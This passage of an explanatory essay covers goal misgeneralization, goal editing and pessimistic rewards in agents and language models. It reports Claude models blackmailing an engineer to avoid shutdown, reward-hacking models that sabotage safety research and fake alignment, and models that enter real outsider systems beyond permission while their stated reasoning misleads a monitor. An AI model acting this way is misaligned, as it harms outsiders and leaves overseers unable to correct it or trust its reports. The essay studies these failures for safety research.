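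Following its suggestion, the researchers ran the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and collected 158 paths. GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of these paths, each in both orders because it tended to favour whichever came second. The researchers trained a reward model on its preferences, then used this reward to train the agent for 25 million more steps. They did this in the *original* mazes because they wanted to study cases in which designers can't change the training environment.

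On mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, the new reward improved performance for seven sizes of the region and matched the original reward for three. It helped most at size 4 and didn't help at size 1, where the cheese and the corner were indistinguishable. The comparison appears to use one agent of each kind for each size, so the exact pattern may be partly due to chance.

GPT-4 correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but solved only 10% of the mazes itself. A supervisor may therefore be able to correct a goal even if it can't do the task. But it has to see situations in which the goals differ, and it needs information about which goal the designers want. GPT-4 got this information from its instructions, which specified that the mouse should get the cheese.

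### Reading and editing goals inside a policy

A different approach is to estimate the implicit objective of an existing policy and write that down. Brown and Young do so from the agent's training history. Their model gives each colour and shape a weight, which together form a vector w. An object with features φ then has the value φ·Sw, where the matrix S reflects how readily agents learn each feature. Training on a goal with features φ_g changes the weights to

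$$w' = w + \frac{1/\tau - \varphi_g \cdot S w}{\lVert S^{\top}\varphi_g \rVert^{2}}\; S^{\top}\varphi_g$$

so that the goal itself ends up with the value 1/τ, which we can set to 1.

Suppose that agents learn all features equally well and that all weights start at 0. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" 0.5 each. If the agent then trains on a red ring, "red" already contributes 0.5, so only the remaining 0.5 is divided between "red" and "ring". "Red" rises to 0.75 and "ring" to 0.25, while "cross" stays at 0.5. The model therefore predicts that this agent will prefer a blue cross to a blue ring, even though its latest task was to reach rings. Brown and Young fitted the model to agents with one stage of training, and it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. This worked because they knew beforehand that colour and shape mattered, whereas in CoinRun a feature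 list without "position" would have missed the agent's goal.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a distribution over rewards from behaviour. They pair answers from a language model trained to be less toxic with answers from the original model, treat the trained model's answers as preferred, and look for weighted sums of text features that explain the preferences. Training the original model on the average inferred reward reduced toxicity about as much as training it on the true reward did.

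A pessimist needs a distribution like this, but this one may understate the uncertainty because Bou and colleagues approximate it by treating the weights as independent. If "coin" and "end" were two features that always occurred together, the data would determine only the sum of their weights and leave the difference as uncertain as before. The approximation can't represent this. It would narrow the uncertainty about both weights as data came in, which would wrongly suggest to the auditor that the data showed how the goal divides between them.

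Researchers can also inspect the policy itself. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as human-readable decision trees. In a grid world where the goal and the lava never moved during training, the tree showed before any test that the agent would fail if they moved. When tested on levels where they had moved, the agent got stuck, which is closer to capability misgeneralization than to competent pursuit of a wrong goal.

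Large networks are harder to read, and reading a goal doesn't guarantee control over it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square in a grid. A small network could recover the goal's approximate position from the model's activations. But edits to a single layer didn't change the model's moves, and edits to all layers at once changed them only at certain positions in the text. When there was a key but no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs.

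In other systems, edits do redirect behaviour. When Mini and colleagues replaced the activity of the cheese-tracking channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the replacement came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than editing the channels, so other parts of the network must track it too. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found plans inside an agent that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban, although its designers had given it no model to plan with, and showed that altering these plans changed the agent's behaviour.

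The most striking edits are in robots that follow written instructions. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) replaced the instruction with filler and supplied a goal by editing one layer. This worked in four robot policies. In one of them, π0.5, the robot completed the chosen task in 74 of 150 runs. *Editing the Goal* (Perales Valdes and Garg, 2026) overrode a real instruction in the same policy. The text stayed the same, but the edit replaced the internal features of its goal word, for instance replacing those of "stove" with those of "wooden cabinet". In one simulated scene, the robot then picked up the bowl specified by the edit instead of the one in the instruction in 20 of 20 runs, while random edits of the same kind never had this effect. The number of successful runs ranged from 0 to 20 depending on the scene, the layer and the method of choosing features.

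Perales Valdes and Garg used only scenes in which the robot needs its instruction. In one set of ten tasks, the robot succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts with no instruction. A robot that does the usual thing regardless of its instruction is more like the CoinRun agent, and editing the instruction is unlikely to help.

An editable goal is also not enough by itself to calculate a worst case. Designers can run the robot once with "stove" and once with "wooden cabinet" and see whether its actions differ. A difference would be a useful reason to stop and ask. But maximin also requires an estimate of how bad the first action would be if the second goal were the right one, and editing the goal doesn't provide that.

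Some methods intervene while the network is still learning. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an earlier method that blocks labelled concepts in a model's activations during further training. The paper's own method finds the concept's direction from the weight changes, without labels, and removes only the spurious correlation. Applied to CoinRun, such a method would still need a reason to treat "end" as spurious and "coin" as the goal.

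### Training a policy on a pessimistic reward

One could object that the distinction between explicit and implicit goals is too sharp, because designers can put pessimism into the reward before training and the trained policy will reflect it even though it stores no reward. This objection is partly right, since an agent that loses reward for touching unfamiliar things may well learn to stay away from them.

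But a reward affects the policy only through the situations that occur in training. Policy-gradient methods like PPO follow, roughly, the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi},\, a \sim \pi_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; A(s,a)\bigr]$$

where d^π is the distribution of states that the agent visits. A state that it never visits contributes nothing. Suppose designers train on the lower of the two rewards "end" and "coin" at every step. If the coin is always at the end, both rewards are 1 at the same moment and 0 otherwise, so the lower of them is the same as either. With the same random seed, training on this pessimistic reward would produce exactly the same network as training on "end" or "coin" alone.

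A planner that keeps its candidate rewards can use them to evaluate a new situation when it arises. The k-of-N policies that asked for help with pictures of clothing worked this way, since the planner applied its ensemble of rewards to those pictures. To do the same, a frozen policy would have needed similar pictures in its training.

The objection is stronger if training can include levels where the coin has been moved. Designers may be able to generate such levels without knowing the correct reward in them, and pessimism about the reward then gives the agent something to learn. In the example with the call, a policy trained on the worst case would learn to call. The prudent CoinRun agent comes closest to testing this, though it averaged its two rewards instead of taking the worst case.

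Training also doesn't have to include every kind of level, because networks generalize. The agent that Shah and colleagues trained with coins only near the end learned to collect them anywhere. Caution might generalize in the same way from a few unlabelled levels to many others. It might also generalize too little, or too far, to levels where the coin is at the end and the agent doesn't need to call anyone. The reward used in training doesn't determine which happens.

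## Language models: cautious reward models and learned values

A language model is also a trained policy with no separate store of goals, but the people who train it often do keep an explicit reward estimate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. Training then pushes the language model towards answers that score well. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, write the usual objective as

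$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, r is the reward model's score, and π_ref is the language model before this training. D is relative entropy, so the second term penalizes the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour, and β sets the size of the penalty.

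The reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it overrates some bad answers, and long training tends to make the language model produce them. The language model may learn to flatter people or to write at needless length. Pessimism here means lowering the reward wherever the reward model is uncertain.

Hahami and colleagues point out that only the reward is uncertain in this setting. Adding a given word to a text always produces the same longer text, so an adversary has no uncertain transitions to exploit. Writing an answer is therefore close to a pure reward-robust MDP, unless the model uses tools with unpredictable results.

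### Ten reward models and a suspicious answer

An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single number, which doesn't show how reliable that number is. Hahami and colleagues replace it with a distribution p over possible rewards, which designers can approximate by training several reward models. An adversary may swap p for a worse distribution Q, but pays more the further Q is from p. The lowest total it can reach is the effective reward:

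$$\tilde r \;=\; \min_{Q}\bigl\{\mathbb{E}_{Q}[r] + \beta\, D(Q\,\|\,p)\bigr\} \;=\; -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{p}\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr]$$

This β could differ from the one in the training objective, but they use the same value for simplicity.

Suppose ten reward models score two answers. All ten give the plain answer 1. Eight give the suspicious answer 2, and the other two give it −2. The suspicious answer's average is 1.2, so training on the average would favour it. The table compares the exact effective reward with a common approximation, μ − σ²/2β, where μ is the average of the ten scores and σ² is their variance (2.84 for the suspicious answer).

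| β | Suspicious answer, exact | Suspicious answer, shortcut | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 | 1 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −4.49 | 1 |

The effective reward approaches the average score as β grows and the lowest score as β shrinks. Earlier researchers had used the average, the lowest score and the shortcut without a common theory behind them. The shortcut is exact if the scores follow a bell curve, but it can be far off when they don't. For example, if eight of the ten reward models give high scores and two give low ones, the shortcut with β at 0.25 falls far below the lowest score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small ensembles, because the finer shape of a distribution is hard to estimate from a few scores. With five reward models, even the estimate of the variance has a typical error of about 71%.

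Pessimism makes the suspicious answer less common but doesn't eliminate it. If the language model originally gave the two answers equally often and β is 1, it picks the suspicious one 55% of the time after training on the average reward and 19% of the time after training on the pessimistic effective reward. Each reward model alone would multiply an answer's weight by e^(r/β), where r is the score it gives that answer. Averaging the scores multiplies the weight by the geometric mean of these factors, while the effective reward multiplies it by their harmonic mean, which depends more on the low factors.

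A distribution over rewards doesn't produce caution by itself. Hahami and colleagues also derive a formula with the opposite signs, using a Bayesian argument without an adversary. Under this formula, disagreement among the reward models raises an answer's score, and with β at 1 the suspicious answer scores 1.78.

The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. It cites earlier tests in which pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking, but also a finding that reward models can share the same failures. If all ten models had given the suspicious answer a reward of 2, its effective reward would be 2 for every β. Standard training also makes reward models' uncertainty less trustworthy, because it labels a slight preference the same as a clear one.

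### Choosing among sampled answers

A cheaper method needs only one reward model. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a prompt, and the program returns the one with the highest score. A larger N gives more chances of a good answer, but also more chances of a bad one that the reward model overrates. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty for unfamiliar answers:

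$$\hat r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) \;=\; \hat r(x,y) \;-\; \lambda\,\bigl\lVert P_\theta(x,y) - T(x,y)\bigr\rVert^{2}$$

T is the list of numbers the reward model computes at one of its internal layers. P is a separate network that learns to predict T from the language model's ordinary answers. P predicts poorly when an answer is unusual, so its squared error measures how unfamiliar the answer is. Yu and colleagues call this "caution" because it reverses "curiosity", a method that rewards an agent for reaching places where such predictions fail.

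Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, wrote up to 512 answers to each problem in three sets: GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (other kinds of reasoning). P was trained only on GSM8K. Each cell gives the accuracy at the best N, then at N = 512.

| What selects the answer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
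| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution raised the best accuracy and removed most of the later decline. On the harder sets, ignoring the reward model's score and returning the most familiar answer worked better. Similarly, the simulated hoppers did well with rewards of zero because staying close to their records was already good behaviour. Returning the most familiar answer would presumably work badly on problems where the language model's usual answer is wrong.

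On one GSM8K problem, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The answer lacked the final line that the instructions required, and Yu and colleagues think this is probably why it counted as unfamiliar. So the penalty may not have detected the faulty arithmetic, and it might not have penalized a wrong answer in the right format.

P also has to predict T well, but not for unusual answers. Larger versions of P predicted T more accurately but led to lower accuracy on the problems, because they could predict T for unusual answers too. When Yu and colleagues replaced T with the output of a random network, accuracy at N = 512 never rose above 74.9%.

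Yu and colleagues expect their results to carry over to safety and alignment tasks, but they tested only reasoning. Best-of-N sampling also leaves the language model, and whatever values it has, unchanged. Pessimistic RLHF does change the model, though only through the answers it gives during training. A pessimistic reward model can reduce the exploitation of reward errors, but neither paper tests whether it also improves the model's values in new situations.

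### Which training carried over

Researchers usually infer a language model's values from the choices it makes when considerations conflict, much as they infer a maze agent's implicit objective from its route. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied such choices in models made by the AI company Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). In their tests, a model works as an agent in a fictional organization and can advance its assigned goal, or avoid a shutdown, by doing something unethical. Some Claude 4 models blackmailed an engineer.

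Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of the training against harmful behaviour had used chats without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on expectations from its original training text, which includes science fiction about badly behaved AIs. They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of further training.

| Further training | Misbehaviour on the tests |
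|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas, with the model behaving well | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with the model also explaining its values | About 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of these explained dilemmas | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as 28 times as much training on explained dilemmas, even though the advice resembled the tests much less than the other data did. It also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit. Training on close copies of the tests improved test scores without reducing misbehaviour on the audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because it removes a warning sign while leaving most of the problem in place.

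Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting the training examples with the reward model from RLHF, and this worked even less well than the earlier selection method, which had left misbehaviour at 15%. They think that this reward model, like Claude itself, was poorly calibrated about what good behaviour looks like in these dilemmas. A pessimistic reward model might have lowered some of the mistaken scores if it had been uncertain about them. But it couldn't have supplied better answers to learn from, which accounted for most of the improvement. When they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to follow its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%.

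In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories resembled the test. The benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Even adding descriptions of tools to ordinary chats helped a little, though the model never needed the tools.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on the documents they trained on beforehand. As in the levels with the coin at the end, the feedback can fit more than one goal, so making the reward more cautious on the same examples wouldn't necessarily reveal which goal the model had learned.

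Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability, the study of a network's inner workings, partly to anticipate how training will shape its models' alignment. Some training against specific failures has generalized well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on larger models. These failures already had public benchmarks, so the results may not extend to failures that are harder to measure. *Teaching Claude Why* reports both good and poor generalization, and its comparisons suggest that how well the training generalized depended more on its content than on its similarity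 to the test.

### When cheating in training spreads

Pessimism about rewards might still improve a model's values indirectly, by stopping it from learning to cheat. mbgsec's *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) discusses an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to exploit faulty rewards during training went on to sabotage safety research, cooperate with hackers and pretend to be better aligned than they were. Learning to cheat led to less of this other misbehavior when the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable. So how the model interprets the cheating seems to matter, as well as how often it cheats.

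In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had deliberately trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking. In a simplified simulation of an attack on another company, this variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models tested did so.

These results are a reason to prevent reward hacking, but reward-model uncertainty won't catch every kind. A faulty program that awards full marks to a cheating solution does so every time. Ten copies of it would agree, so the effective reward would equal the ordinary one. Designers would need another source of doubt, such as a second test or a person who reads the solution.

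### A hard case: real systems mistaken for a simulation

The simulation was part of an alignment assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems belonging to outsiders. All four happened during security exercises in which the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misconfiguration. Anthropic at first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. After further study, it concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

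Claude Mythos 5 showed this most clearly. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the outputs it had received during the incident, one output at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified signs of real systems in about 1% of its steps.

The assessment doesn't discuss pessimism, so we can only infer from its experiments whether caution about the world, the goal, or both would have helped. Suppose a planner can continue the exercise or stop, and stopping is worth 0. If the goal is "finish the task", continuing is worth 1 whether the surroundings are real or simulated. If the goal is "finish without harming outsiders", continuing is worth 1 in a simulation and −100 in the real world.

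| What the planner treats as uncertain | What it takes for granted | Worst case for continuing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world | "Finish the task" | 1 | Continue |
| The goal | The surroundings are simulated | 1 | Continue |
| The world | "Finish without harming outsiders" | −100 | Stop |
| Both | Neither | −100 | Stop |

The planner in the first row, like the hospital robot without an injury penalty, can still do harm however pessimistic it is about the world. If the goal already counts harm to outsiders, pessimism about the world is enough to make the planner stop. With that goal, even a planner that simply averaged over the possibilities would stop at a 5% chance that its surroundings were real, because continuing would be worth 0.95 − 5 = −4.05.

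In one replay, Mythos 5 put the chance that the system was real at 5%. When asked why it was continuing anyway, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2%. In other replays, researchers edited the evidence to make the surroundings look more real. At one step, these edits raised the share of runs in which the model mentioned that the system might be real from about 11% to 88%, but they didn't significantly change what the model did. When researchers inserted a line stating unambiguously that the system was real, the model always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated substitute.

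So Mythos 5 responded to certainty about harm, but not to a substantial possibility of it. Caution about the world would probably have helped only if it had governed the model's actions as well as its comments and if harm to outsiders had carried enough weight.

An internal research model gives a stronger case for caution about the world. It spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real and wrongly concluded that they were a replica. Later it recognized a real company and stopped. In replays from that point, it stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time, but it always stopped when its reasoning included an added sentence saying that the situation was real. The model also needed an acceptable way to stop. When the instructions let it end a broken task without penalty, it did so in every replay within four turns of losing its original target. This option resembles the call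 to a person in the coin example.

Claude Opus 4.7 correctly said in 89% of replies that its target was a real company, but in 75% it said it had permission to be there. A record showing that the company was long established made no difference. A notice on the system denying permission cut the share of runs in which the model engaged with the system from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit prohibition in the model's instructions cut that share to zero. So doubt about what the people in charge wanted would probably have helped more than doubt about whether the target was real. One could also call permission a fact about the world, just as one can describe a moved coin as a change in either the reward or the dynamics.

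Such doubt helps only if the model's own reasoning doesn't remove it. When Anthropic ran a monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. If a planner built its set of possible worlds from the model's stated beliefs, the set might exclude the possibility that the situation was real just when including it mattered most.

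Later models did better in a simulated security exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the exercise was a simulation, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real system.

Anthropic attributes some of the improvement to better training. It had built tasks that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible, and it rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left early versions of these tasks out of the training of the final Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. A variant trained on more alignment tasks, including this kind, averaged 2.8 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. The impossible tasks work like distinguishing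 levels, because finishing the task and respecting its limits require different behaviour, and the reward favours respecting the limits. Anthropic does not report testing whether a pessimistic reward would have had a similar effect.
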